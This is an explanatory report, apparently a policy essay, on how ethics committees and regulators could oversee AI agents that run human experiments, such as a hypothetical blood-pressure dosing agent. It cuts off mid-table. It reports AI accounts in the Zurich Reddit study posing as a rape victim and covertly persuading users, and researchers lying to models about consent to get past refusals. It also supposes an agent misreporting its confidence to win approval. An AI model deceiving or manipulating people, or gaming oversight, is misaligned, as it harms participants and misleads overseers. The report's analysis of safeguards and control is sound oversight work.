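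The sponsor may transfer tasks to a service provider, such as a software vendor, but remains responsible for the work and must oversee it, including any part the vendor subcontracts. If the sponsor suggests a vendor to help with the investigator's own tasks, the investigator remains responsible for those tasks and makes the final decision on whether the vendor is suitable. A qualified doctor must have overall responsibility for participants' medical care. The vendor must do what its agreement specifies, work to the relevant standards and report incidents that could affect participants' safety or the results. ACRP expects sponsors and trial sites to struggle with the cost of showing that their digital tools work as intended and are ready for an audit.

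These duties are harder to assign when an AI agent chooses doses, because the sponsor buys the software but the software does part of the investigator's job. The vendor may also have built the agent on a general-purpose model from another company. Suppose that company updates its model in week six, and the agent begins to choose slightly higher doses. Each dose is still within the licensed range, so the trial doctor sees nothing wrong. The vendor regards the update as routine and does not mention it, and the AI company does not know the trial exists. More participants faint, and nobody connects this with the update for weeks.

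US law does name someone responsible in such a case. Under the FDA's drug rules, a sponsor can transfer its duties to a contract research firm only in writing, and it keeps any duty that the document does not list. The difficulty is that the sponsor may not have known enough to prevent the harm. It could fix this before the trial by writing into its contracts that:

- the model version stays the same throughout the trial
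- the vendor gives notice of any change, including a change by its own suppliers
- the trial doctor and the sponsor can see the agent's full logs
- a named person can switch the agent off at any hour

An AI company that sells access on standard terms may refuse some of these. The sponsor should then choose a model it can run on its own computers, or do without the agent.

### How the EU differs

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, covers trials of medicines whoever pays for them. Both versions of the drug trial would therefore need ethics review and national authorisation. The regulation defines the investigator as an individual, normally requires that person to be a doctor, and leaves the sponsor responsible for tasks it contracts out. Its lighter rules for low-risk trials of licensed medicines might not help, because the agent would probably count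 as a medical device and the trial would then also be subject to the EU's separate rules on device studies.

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 lets companies test certain high-risk systems on people outside a supervised "sandbox" if a national authority approves the plan. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before they take part.

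As adopted in 2024, Article 60 covers uses on a specific list, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. AI in medical devices is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so the device rules would apply to the dosing agent. The agent's decision would also be hard to reverse once someone had swallowed the tablet. Koko's messages would probably not have been on the list either. An EU company could run a similar test today without an ethics committee, though data protection law would apply.

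Article 2 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and Articles 60 and 61 were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems and opening Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. A sponsor should therefore check the latest text of the Act.

### The planned revision of the Common Rule

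The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is considering loosening the Common Rule. According to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the revision would clarify terms, exempt more low-risk research and allow more flexible review of very small protocol changes. The plan is in the federal regulatory agenda that the White House budget office published on 3 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda Released* (2026). Its number is RIN 0937-AA16, and APLU, an association of public universities, lists it at the proposed rule stage in its *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026).

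According to the official entry, quoted by Gill (2026) in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, leaving the rule as it is can hold back science and work against participants' safety and rights. Gill, a critic of the administration, is most worried about a plan to clarify "undue influence", the improper pressure or reward that can lead someone to join a study. Blizovsky (2026), in *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, a more cautious Hebrew article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, points out that HHS has not published the wording, so nobody can yet tell which studies would become exempt or who would decide. HHS acknowledges that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently.

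HHS had not published a proposed text by early December 2026. The White House normally reviews important rules before publication, but its list of pending reviews, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, did not include this one on 4 December. The list did include an FDA rule on the responsibilities of sponsors and investigators in drug trials, which the White House received on 25 November and which could change some of the duties described above. The FDA is also pursuing its own trial reforms, which RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* calls Operation Trailblazer. Blizovsky reports that the agency plans to finish harmonising its rules with the Common Rule in July 2027.

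There is a reasonable case for easing some requirements. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) recommends matching the strictness of research rules to the risk, which would leave committees more time for dangerous studies. The last revision of the rules reduced committees' work. Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, reports that exempt studies rose by 259% and protocols needing continuing review fell by 44%, but also that protections appeared to suffer.

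New exemptions for low-risk research would probably not cover the blood pressure trial, and the FDA's rules would apply to it regardless. The flexibility for small changes could matter more for AI trials in general. A vendor might describe a model update as a minor technical change even though it changes the advice or dose every participant receives. If HHS goes ahead, it should define a small change by its possible effect on participants and require the sponsor to test each update before anyone treats it as minor.

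## Ethics committee review before the experiment starts

When a trial needs ethics review, the committee approves one fixed protocol, and later changes normally go back to the committee as amendments. Some of these changes come from poor planning. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a government plan to speed up American drug trials, cites a study in which 45% of amendments were at least somewhat avoidable.

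Ethics review before an experiment starts is poorly suited to an AI agent that revises its plan as results come in. If each revision counts as an amendment, the agent has to wait for a committee that may meet once a month, and it loses the speed that made it worth testing. If the agent can revise its plan without an amendment, the committee has approved a trial without knowing what will happen in it.

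### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and covered 1,061 posts.

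Software randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, language models were given only the post. For personalised replies, another model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies and posted the one that an AI judge ranked highest.

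Personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The difference between personalised and generic replies could easily be due to chance, so profiling people without their knowledge, the most intrusive part of the design, added little or nothing to the result.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, reports that the approval was for "values-based arguments" and that the experiment soon went further. The forum's moderators said the researchers switched to personalised arguments without first consulting the committee. Some of the AI accounts also claimed false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter,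 according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The forum's users did not know that they were in an experiment or that software had written the comments. The moderators, whose rules banned AI-generated comments, found out only afterwards. According to iAfrica, the researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. A model that might otherwise refuse to manipulate people without their consent may comply if told that they consented. Ethics committees should therefore not rely on a model's refusals to protect participants from the people who write its instructions.

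A member of the study team read every comment before it was posted to check that none was harmful or unethical. The workload was manageable, with 1,783 comments in total, or about 15 a day, according to The Decoder. The reviewer still let through a comment written in the voice of an invented rape victim. The reviewer belonged to the team that wanted the results, and the team decided for itself what counted as harmful.

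The university had little power to intervene. After the story broke, it said that its committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in 2024 and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but said it could not block publication. It also thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the findings were important and the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, and the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities. Reddit announced that it would take legal action.

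The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. This is partly true, since people may respond differently to a comment if they know a machine wrote it. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, which harmed nobody but could not show how users would react in real discussions. The researchers could still have asked the moderators, who had worked with other research teams. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the claim that the risk was low and pointed to the users' reactions as evidence of harm.

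### Approved limits for the blood pressure trial

A committee can approve limits rather than one plan, and let the AI agent choose freely within them. Committees already do something similar in phase 1 trials, where the protocol gives a rule for choosing the next dose from the results of the last one. The FDA also lets makers of AI devices get advance permission for certain updates through a "predetermined change control plan". HHS wants sponsors to build more flexibility into their first protocol so that they need fewer amendments.

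The limits for the blood pressure trial might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and the sponsor would have to justify each one.

| Subject | Approved limits |
|---|---|
| Actions | The agent may keep, raise or lower the dose of the trial drug, ask for a repeat reading, or alert the trial doctor. It may do nothing else. |
| Doses | Doses stay within the licensed range and move one step at a time, with at least 14 days between increases. An increase requires an average home reading above 135/85 over the past seven days and no dizziness or fainting in that time. The trial doctor approves every increase. |
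| Messages | The agent may send dose notices, reminders and answers to practical questions about the app or the blood pressure monitor. Staff answer questions about symptoms or leaving the trial. The agent may not claim to be human or urge anyone to stay. |
| Model version | The sponsor names the model, its settings and its full instructions, and all three stay the same throughout. |
| Return to the committee | The sponsor must return if it wants to change the model, the instructions or the limits; if a forbidden dose or message reaches a participant; if the doctor rejects more than one in ten proposed increases in a week; or if more than a quarter of the agent's group is on the highest dose. |
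| Power to halt | The trial doctor or a named deputy is on call at all hours. Either can stop the agent alone, without the sponsor's agreement, and return everyone to usual dosing. |

The limits on doses also make human approval practical. Each participant could have at most six increases in 12 weeks, so the agent could propose at most 1,200 valid increases for its 200 participants. That averages about 14 a day, which a doctor could check in half an hour at two minutes each. The protocol also fixes each participant's chance of joining the agent's group at one half, which the agent cannot change.

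The sponsor should enforce the limits on actions and doses with ordinary software that sits between the agent and the app and blocks anything outside those limits. Telling the agent to stay within them is not enough, because language models do not always follow instructions. Ordinary software cannot judge messages as reliably as it can check actions and doses. The Zurich case suggests that someone outside the trial team, such as a hospital safety officer, should read a random sample of the messages every week.

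Before approving the limits, the committee should identify the worst thing the agent could do without breaking any of them. If the drug comes in four doses, the agent could take a frail 80-year-old from the lowest to the highest within five weeks. The doctor would approve each step, but might never see the whole sequence. If the committee would not accept this from a human investigator, it should lengthen the gap between increases or require a clinic visit before the highest dose. Limits on single decisions can also miss a pattern across the group, so the table includes a condition on how many people are on the highest dose.

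Limits can also be too wide to protect participants. A limit of "any dose within the licensed range" would leave the committee with almost no control over the treatment, although it would be easy to write and would spare the sponsor many amendments.

### What the review frameworks cover

Three recent publications offer guidance on reviewing AI studies, but all are more useful when the AI is being tested than when it runs the experiment.

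The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), developed with the research services company WCG, gives reviewers seven questions covering whether the study is research on people, what the AI does in it, what the protocol says about the algorithm, and how much risk the study involves. Further questions depend on the system's stage of development. Those most relevant to approved limits are whether the AI is "locked" or keeps learning, how far it may adapt, and what would trigger another review. The framework suggests no thresholds, so two committees could follow it and set very different limits.

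If an AI system only helps to administer the research, the framework provides a separate checklist of nine questions and adds that such uses may be outside the committee's remit. The agents in the psychology studies by Wehr and colleagues would probably get only this checklist, even though they did most of the experimenters' work. The questions cover who is responsible for the AI and whether people can override it, but not what the AI may do without permission. The blood pressure agent would get the full review because it directly influences treatment.

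Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, match the review to the AI system's stage of development. In stage 1 the system learns from data, usually old records. In stage 2 people examine its outputs but nobody acts on them. In stage 3 the outputs influence real decisions. Before any of this, the researchers must state what the system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions nobody may base on it. For stage 3, the committee should make sure that:

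- participants and professionals can override the AI without penalty
- participants know when AI is involved in decisions about them, with some exceptions
- a monitoring plan sets triggers in advance for changing, suspending or ending the study
- the researchers have a plan for switching the system off

This comes closest to approved limits. Under the framework, the blood pressure trial belongs in stage 3, and the agent should go through stage 2 first. For a few weeks, it could propose doses for real patients while their doctors treated them as usual without seeing the proposals. Before anyone took a dose the agent had chosen, the committee would know how often it tried to exceed its limits.

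There is little evidence that the framework protects participants better. Eto and colleagues presented it at more than 28 institutions and conferences, at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, and reviewers said it made them more confident. But Eto and colleagues criticise an earlier set of review questions because its pilot study measured reviewers' attitudes and did not show that participants were better protected, and the same objection applies to their own work. Their examples also assume that a surgeon, adviser or counsellor stands between the AI and the person affected. An agent that runs an experiment takes many actions itself, and a combination of those actions may cause harm even if each one looks acceptable.

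In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked experts how the usual principles of research ethics apply to AI. They used a modified Delphi process, in which a panel answers anonymous surveys, sees a summary of the results and then discusses them. The 14 panellists, all based in the US, included specialists in eye medicine, AI, bioethics and health policy as well as patient advocates. They considered a trial of software that screens young people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist. Twelve answered open questions in the first survey, ten rated statements in the second, and 13 took part in the final discussion.

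At least 80% of the raters agreed with nine statements, including that researchers must first compare the software with an eye specialist's care and that they should find out how the risks differ between populations. Between 60% and 80% agreed that AI trials need a new ethical framework that better anticipates later consequences. The panel was evenly split on whether evaluating clinical AI differs significantly from evaluating any other treatment. Panellists who saw little difference noted that bias and poor consent are old problems in research. Others thought that clinicians may not understand an AI tool's limitations, or that results from one hospital may not apply at another. With only ten raters, one or two people could have moved a statement from one category to another.

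The panel's nine recommendations include guidance on training data, bias, consent, costs and access to follow-up care. None specifies what an AI system may do during a trial or who can stop it. That is reasonable for software that analyzes a photograph of the eye and gives a result, since people still design and run the trial. But the panel's disagreement therefore has little bearing on AI experimenters, which do require something new. A committee that approves a human investigator checks their qualifications and relies on their judgment between reviews. With an AI agent, the committee must write down much more of that judgment beforehand.

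### What human reviewers miss

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested whether ethics committees would approve a dangerous study. GAO described the test in *Human Subjects Research*. Its investigators invented a company and a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. The gel resembled products that the FDA gives as examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators sent the protocol to three commercial committees. Two rejected it as unsafe, but the third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it.

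Coast's reviewers had not checked the company's false claim that the FDA had cleared the gel for sale. HHS was also deceived and accepted GAO's application for a made-up institution with a made-up ethics committee. Coast closed later that year.

Three committees are too few to estimate how often human review fails, but the test shows that one committee can approve a study that others consider plainly dangerous. Coast could have discovered the false claim with a simple search, and software can do this kind of checking for every application. The other two committees needed medical judgment to see that the gel itself was dangerous, and it is less clear that AI can replace that judgment.

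### AI that drafts and reviews applications

Ethics review is expensive, so universities have good reason to want help. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, cite annual ethics committee budgets of about $295,000 to $2.5 million, and one leading US centre told them it spent about $4.5 million in 2024. Researchers give one drafting tool a short description of the study, a hypothesis, the entry criteria and the type of design, and it reportedly searches the literature and writes a draft protocol.

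AI applications that offer help with ethics committee paperwork may not be able to explain much about ethics review. Hosseini and colleagues report early results from a systematic review of 42 of them. Only four had been trained specifically for this purpose, one of them on a single consent form. Only five could describe what a committee does, which research it reviews and what consent normally requires.

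There is even less evidence on AI as a reviewer. One study gave ten ethics cases to ChatGPT, Google Bard and Poe Assistant. The chatbots identified conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the answers. Current models would probably do better. But Hosseini and colleagues found no published study of whether custom-built review tools are valid or reliable, so as of January 2026 nobody knew how many dangerous protocols such a tool would miss.

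Researchers could run a test like GAO's by inserting known faults into old applications, such as a wrong dose, a missing risk or a false claim of FDA clearance. They could then compare how many faults the AI, a human committee and the two together find, and how many false alarms each raises. Before relying on an AI, a committee should see such results for the version it plans to use.

If the applicant and the ethics committee both use AI, the review may also miss an omission that is repeated throughout the application. Suppose a model leaves fainting out of its summary of a blood pressure drug's safety data, then writes a protocol and a consent form that don't mention it either. A second model that checks these documents against one another will find them consistent. The committee can reduce this risk by using a different model from the applicant's and giving it the original safety data.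 The committee also needs to know where any text it enters into the model is sent, since applications may contain details that identify a small community and that researchers would never publish.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that people must always make the final decision, because ethics review involves value judgments. They are right, but a human decision does not protect participants if committee members read only the AI's summary. At least one member should read the full protocol and consent form before seeing that summary.

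### The cost of slow review

Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that ethics review causes deaths by delaying good treatments. A major example is ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. It found that aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug each reduced deaths. US rules required much more detailed consent forms than British rules did, which slowed recruitment in America. Whitney argues that thousands of people died because this delayed the results.

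The argument is strong when a treatment works as well as aspirin did, but a committee does not know in advance which treatments will, and many turn out to be useless or harmful. Delaying those causes few deaths and may prevent some. An estimate based only on successful trials also leaves out the people whom committees protected by rejecting or changing dangerous trials, who are hard to count. The ISIS-2 delay came largely from the consent rules, so a faster committee applying the same rules would not have prevented much of it.

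The US government has nevertheless made speed a priority. In June 2026 HHS introduced Operation TrialBlazer, which it presents as a response to competition from China and Australia. HHS says that ethics approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can delay the first patient's enrollment in an American trial by up to 13 months, while Australian trials can start within 70 days of the final protocol. HHS does not say how much of the 13 months is due to ethics committees, and it names budget and contract negotiations as key obstacles. Speeding up ethics review alone may therefore save much less than 13 months.

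Some of the proposals would save time without weakening protection. Some committees wait for FDA permission to take effect before they look at a protocol, but they could review it while they wait. The FDA also plans to let sponsors see online when it has finished reviewing an amendment. On 15 September, the agency launched a pilot programme that pairs drug companies with research institutions to get new medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The institutions will both help develop applications and review them, which could make them reluctant to criticise their own work, although the FDA keeps the final decision.

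The most important proposal for ethics committees would end duplicate reviews. In a privately funded trial at several hospitals, each hospital's committee may review the same protocol. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed requiring US institutions in such trials to rely on a single committee. In 2026, HHS said the FDA was still "considering rulemaking" on this. The Common Rule already requires a single committee for most federally funded research at more than one site.

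A single committee would suit AI trials because it would set the same limits at every hospital. If ten hospitals' committees each set different limits for the blood pressure agent, the trial would in effect be testing ten different agents. One committee could also hire an AI specialist whom ten small ones could not afford. But GAO's test shows that a sponsor free to choose its committee could avoid the stricter ones. If three hospitals had reviewed the fake gel separately, with the same results, two of them would have refused to use it. Under a single-committee rule, the sponsor could have taken it to Coast and used it at all three. If the FDA adopts the rule, it should require sponsors to tell the chosen committee about any earlier rejection and the reasons for it.

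## Equipoise: when people may be assigned to treatments

Before an ethics committee approves a randomised trial, it must decide whether it is fair to assign people's treatments by chance. Suppose the doctor in the blood pressure trial has come to believe that the AI agent doses better than doctors do. A patient joins, and the randomisation software assigns them to the usual-dosing group. The doctor must now give this patient what the doctor thinks is the worse treatment for the sake of future patients, which in ordinary care would wrong the patient.

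The usual defence of assigning patients to treatments is that the doctor does not wrong them if there is real uncertainty, called equipoise, about which treatment is better. But ethicists disagree about whose uncertainty matters and how much is needed. AI systems that predict trial results make both questions harder, because a good enough prediction might end the uncertainty before anyone joins the trial.

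### One doctor's uncertainty

The law professor Charles Fried introduced the term "equipoise" into research ethics in 1974. As London explains in *Equipoise* (2020), Fried thought that doctors owe each patient complete loyalty and must do everything they can for that patient's health. On this view, a doctor may assign treatments at random only after weighing each one's possible benefits and harms by their probabilities and finding that neither treatment is better. If two drugs each have a 75% chance of helping but one helps more, the doctor must prescribe that one.

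Hardly any trial could meet this standard. Doctors usually have at least a slight preference, and investigators often propose a trial because early evidence has made a new treatment look promising. Even a doctor who started with no preference would soon develop one. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, points out that the first pair of patients contributes as much to the statistical result as the last pair, so a doctor who feels uneasy about enrolling people near the end of a trial should feel just as uneasy after the first two. London adds that Fried's rule lets doctors randomise patients where a trial is least useful, when they already have good evidence that two drugs work equally well.

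### Disagreement among experts

Freedman's alternative, "clinical equipoise", exists when expert doctors honestly disagree, or soon will, about which treatment is better. Each doctor may feel sure of the answer, as long as they recognise that the colleagues who disagree are competent and have evidence too. Freedman required that experts disagree in this way when a trial starts, and that investigators design the trial so that a successful result could be expected to settle the disagreement. A trial with conditions so artificial that no doctor would act on the result fails the second requirement.

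This version still holds when a doctor has a hunch about which treatment is better, because Freedman takes good medicine to be what the profession can justify with public evidence. Doctors earn their licences by learning what the profession has validated, and nobody could sue them for malpractice for failing to follow a private hunch. Which doctor a patient sees is also partly luck, and the patient in the usual-dosing group could just as easily have gone to an equally competent doctor who distrusted the agent. London makes the related point that without the trial, patients would still get one treatment or the other, depending on where they live, what their insurance covers or who is on call, and doctors would not learn which is better.

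On this view, investigators can tell an ethics committee that they would want the new treatment for their own families and still run the trial. Freedman accepted this awkward consequence, but he thought investigators with a firm preference based on more than a hunch could be obliged to tell patients about it and to add that other experts disagree.

### Is research a form of care?

Fried and Freedman both assumed that an investigator owes participants what a doctor owes patients. Miller and Brody, in *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), reject this assumption and want to abandon clinical equipoise. In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007), they argue that it confuses two principles. The first, which everyone accepts, is that a trial should address a question whose answer is unknown. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that investigators may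 never give anyone a treatment they know to be inferior. For example, investigators may not know whether a new antidepressant works better than a placebo, and may have good scientific reasons to find out. Clinical equipoise still forbids the trial, because doctors already have antidepressants that work.

Miller and Brody also think that clinical equipoise gives a strange picture of medical care. No good doctor would choose a patient's pills by coin toss and then avoid finding out which pills the patient got. Trials also include blood tests and scans that carry small risks and do nothing for the patient. Miller and Brody ask why participants who may accept those risks for the sake of knowledge may not also accept the discomfort of six weeks on a placebo. They would let investigators pursue knowledge for the general good, within firm limits that protect participants from exploitation. A trial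 could give some people an inferior treatment if the question was worth answering, the extra risk was not excessive and the participants had consented.

Miller and Brody are right that a randomised trial is not ordinary care, and doctors should tell people this when they join. But their alternative, a ban on exploitation, gives a committee little help in deciding when a risk is excessive. Clinical equipoise provides a benchmark, since participants should do no worse than they would with some competent doctor. Miller and Brody suggest that a ban on exploitation may not be enough, and that investigators might also have to give participants as much medical benefit as the protocol allows. In a trial where some people get slightly worse blood pressure treatment for 12 weeks, the two approaches would probably lead to the same decision. They could lead to very different decisions in a cancer trial,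 where someone given an inferior treatment can die as a result.

### How much disagreement is enough?

Freedman thought that clinical equipoise ended when no open-minded doctor who knew the results would still choose the treatment that did worse. This leaves open how many doctors have to disagree. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to a critic of trials that shift assignment as data arrive, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) argue that expert opinion need not divide equally. They reason that if 40% of experts prefer a treatment, those experts may ethically give it to all their own patients, so it cannot be wrong to give trial participants some chance of receiving it.

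The argument is convincing when the minority is 40% of experts, but it would apply equally to a minority of 2%, even if most of them owned shares in the company. Baas and colleagues, who include London, therefore require the minority to be "reasonable", and someone has to judge what is reasonable.

How much experts disagree also depends on the question. In *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether one treatment produces a certain outcome more often and whether it is better for patients. Experts might agree that the agent lowers blood pressure further but disagree about whether that is worth more fainting and a new dose decision every morning. Heynemann and colleagues think equipoise should concern the broader question, though they accept that people will weigh the outcomes differently.

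### London's test for each participant

Experts can disagree about a treatment in general and still agree about a particular patient. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* therefore treats clinical equipoise as necessary but not sufficient, and adds a "clinical judgment principle" to protect individual patients. Under this principle, a doctor may not offer someone a place in a trial if the doctor believes it would be medically irresponsible and has evidence that ought to convince colleagues. London objects that if this duty is weaker than a doctor's ordinary duty to a patient, Fried's problem remains, and if it is just as strong, Fried's difficulties return.

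London starts from the respect that free and equal people owe one another, whatever their profession. Investigators must first remove every risk that is unnecessary for getting useful knowledge. This requirement covers the extra blood tests. Then, if illness threatens someone's basic interests, the trial must give that person care at least as good as what a reasonable minority of experts would consider best. Both treatments must meet this standard for each participant.

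In the blood pressure trial, equipoise might not hold for an 82-year-old who has fallen twice this year. Specialists who disagree about dosing by an AI agent for most adults could all agree that this patient needs slow changes, made by a clinician who can watch them walk. The investigator should then keep the patient out of the trial, even though a healthy 50-year-old could join.

London's account also suits trials that AI systems help to run. London objects that if equipoise rests on doctors' duties, different standards apply to the same study when a psychologist or an economist runs it. The same problem arises with an AI agent, which has no medical duties even though the participants face the same risks.

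### How well AI predicts trial results

Heynemann and colleagues describe a paradox in drug development identified by the ethicists Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman. Companies want phase 2 trials to predict phase 3 results more accurately, but better predictions may remove the uncertainty among experts that justifies running phase 3. An accurate AI forecast could have the same effect without any earlier trial.

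The best test so far of forecasts about which treatment will do better comes from *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,462 questions about 554 drug trials whose results became public only after a cutoff date. Most were about whether a treatment would do significantly better than the comparison on a given outcome. To check for early leaks of results, the researchers ran automated web searches, then checked 50 trials by hand, spending up to four hours on each. They found one doubtful case, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn, and removed that trial.

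The best systems reached a balanced accuracy of 72% on the winter set's superiority questions and 74% on the summer set's. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", so guessing gives 50%. Simple statistical models scored 64% and 68%. Claude Opus 4.5's score on whether a trial would meet a stated goal fell from 80% in the winter set to 58% in the summer set. Its training data ran past the winter cutoff, so the data may have included some of the winter results. But GPT-5's score fell almost as far, from 78% to 58%, and Wang and colleagues did not flag it as contaminated, so the summer questions were probably harder too. Both models are now out of date, and current ones may do better.

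Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, tested newer models on a different task, predicting whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. Given the registry entries of 675 past trials, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Much of that score came from clues in the registry and memory of the trials rather than foresight. The registry replaces a trial's planned number of participants with the actual number, which tends to be low if the trial stopped early. The model could also give the exact registry number of 69% of the trials from their design alone, so it had clearly seen them before. On 136 trials whose final status appeared in the registry from December 2025 onward, and without the enrolment figure, it scored 0.72 and three other models scored between 0.57 and 0.65.

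Even a perfect score on Fezzi's task would not end equipoise, because lack of benefit was the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials. Many stopped because they could not recruit enough people or ran out of money. A committee told that an AI "predicts trial outcomes with 92% accuracy" should ask which outcomes, and whether they were already public.

### Digital twins as controls

A digital twin is a computer model that uses one patient's records to predict how that patient's illness will develop, for example under a given treatment. If a twin could predict how each participant would have done on usual dosing, the sponsor could compare the agent's results with those predictions and put fewer people, or nobody, in the usual-dosing group. This would appeal to a team that already thought the agent was better, because fewer participants would get the treatment the team considered worse.

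This requires predictions that are right on average, which is harder than ranking patients correctly. A model that gives one patient a 20% risk of dying and another 40% has ranked them correctly even if the true risks are 2% and 4%. *TwinWeaver* (2026) reports this weakness in a cancer model tested on two past trials. The model ranked patients well, but its probabilities needed better calibration because they did not closely enough match how often the events happened.

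In the blood pressure trial, suppose the twins predict an average reading of 138 on usual dosing. People in trials often take their tablets more reliably than other patients, so a real usual-dosing group might have averaged 135. If the agent's group also averages 135, the agent will appear to lower blood pressure by three points even though it made no difference. Doctors could then adopt it for thousands of patients because of an error in the twins. The sponsor should keep a randomised usual-dosing group, at least until twins have accurately predicted the results of such groups in several similar trials.

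Researchers have tried something similar in social science. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* describes using GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people answer questions, but that text is little help in predicting how one person's body will respond to a higher dose.

### What a forecast should count for

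Suppose someone publishes a model's forecast that dosing by an AI agent will beat usual dosing. The ethics committee could count the forecast as one expert's opinion, give it to the experts as evidence, or ignore it until someone validates the model.

Counting the model as an expert would let sponsors manipulate London's test, which depends on what a minority of experts believe. A sponsor could query five models and claim five experts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared three models on 568 forecasting questions, reports that AI systems make correlated errors, so matching answers from five models may be worth little more than one answer. A sponsor could also use a model to create disagreement where none exists. Freedman thought a trial of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy, would be unethical whatever the political pressure, because no expert supported it, and a favourable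 answer from one model should not change that.

Ignoring unvalidated forecasts keeps out exaggerated claims, but it could also mean ignoring a warning. If an untested model predicts that the agent will make people with kidney disease faint, someone should investigate before any of them join the trial. Validating the model is also difficult, because there appear to be no published trials of such agents to test it on, and a model that predicts drug trials well may not predict software trials well.

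The committee should therefore treat a forecast as evidence and weigh it by the model's record. Suppose experts give a new treatment a 30% chance of being better than the standard one, and a model predicts that it will be. Suppose also that the model is right 74% of the time, whether or not the new treatment is better. The odds of 3 to 7 become 3 × 74 to 7 × 26, or 222 to 182, which is a chance of about 55%. Starting from 50%, the same forecast would raise the chance to 74%. The real change would usually be smaller, because the model draws on many of the same studies as the experts. In either case, experts could still reasonably disagree about which treatment is better.

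If a model had correctly predicted 97 of the last 100 comparable trials, few open-minded doctors would still choose the treatment it predicted would do worse, and the committee should normally refuse to let investigators randomly assign anyone to that treatment. Investigators might still need trials to measure harms that the model did not predict. They would also have to keep running some trials to check that the model was still accurate.

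### Why the AI's own confidence cannot settle it

*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* rejects the idea that equipoise is one individual's belief, or that each treatment must be judged equally likely to be better. Both ideas would return if an AI agent that designs experiments had to state its confidence that one treatment is better and could go ahead only when the figure was close to 50%. This would be Fried's rule with the agent in the doctor's place. A trial may be fair when the agent is 90% confident if experts disagree with it for good reasons, and may be unfair when the agent is 50% confident only because it has missed a well-known study.

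The figure may also be unreliable. Fezzi asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the same forecasts six times, and for 21% of the trials its answer jumped between 0 and 100, so a judgment about whether such a trial was fair would depend on when someone asked. The models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had a different fault. Events they gave about a 50% chance usually happened less often than that. Even the best of the three models was much less accurate than the combined forecasts of people on the website Metaculus.

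An agent's developers may also have trained it to complete studies, and reporting a figure near 50% would be the quickest way to get permission. Partly because human investigators have a similar interest in their own trials, they cannot vote when an ethics committee reviews them, and the agent should not have a vote either.

The committee should decide before the trial starts, with advice from specialists who treat high blood pressure and have no stake in the sponsor or the software vendor. It could give ten of them short descriptions of typical participants and ask which treatment they would choose for each. It could then show them the forecast and the model's record, and ask again. If some still choose each treatment for good reasons, the forecast has not ended equipoise. Once results come in, the data monitoring board must take over this judgment.

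### A 75% chance that the agent is better

Suppose a model estimates a 75% chance that agent dosing is better for patients overall, counting both blood pressure and fainting. The four accounts would lead to different decisions.

| Account | May the blood pressure trial go ahead? | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
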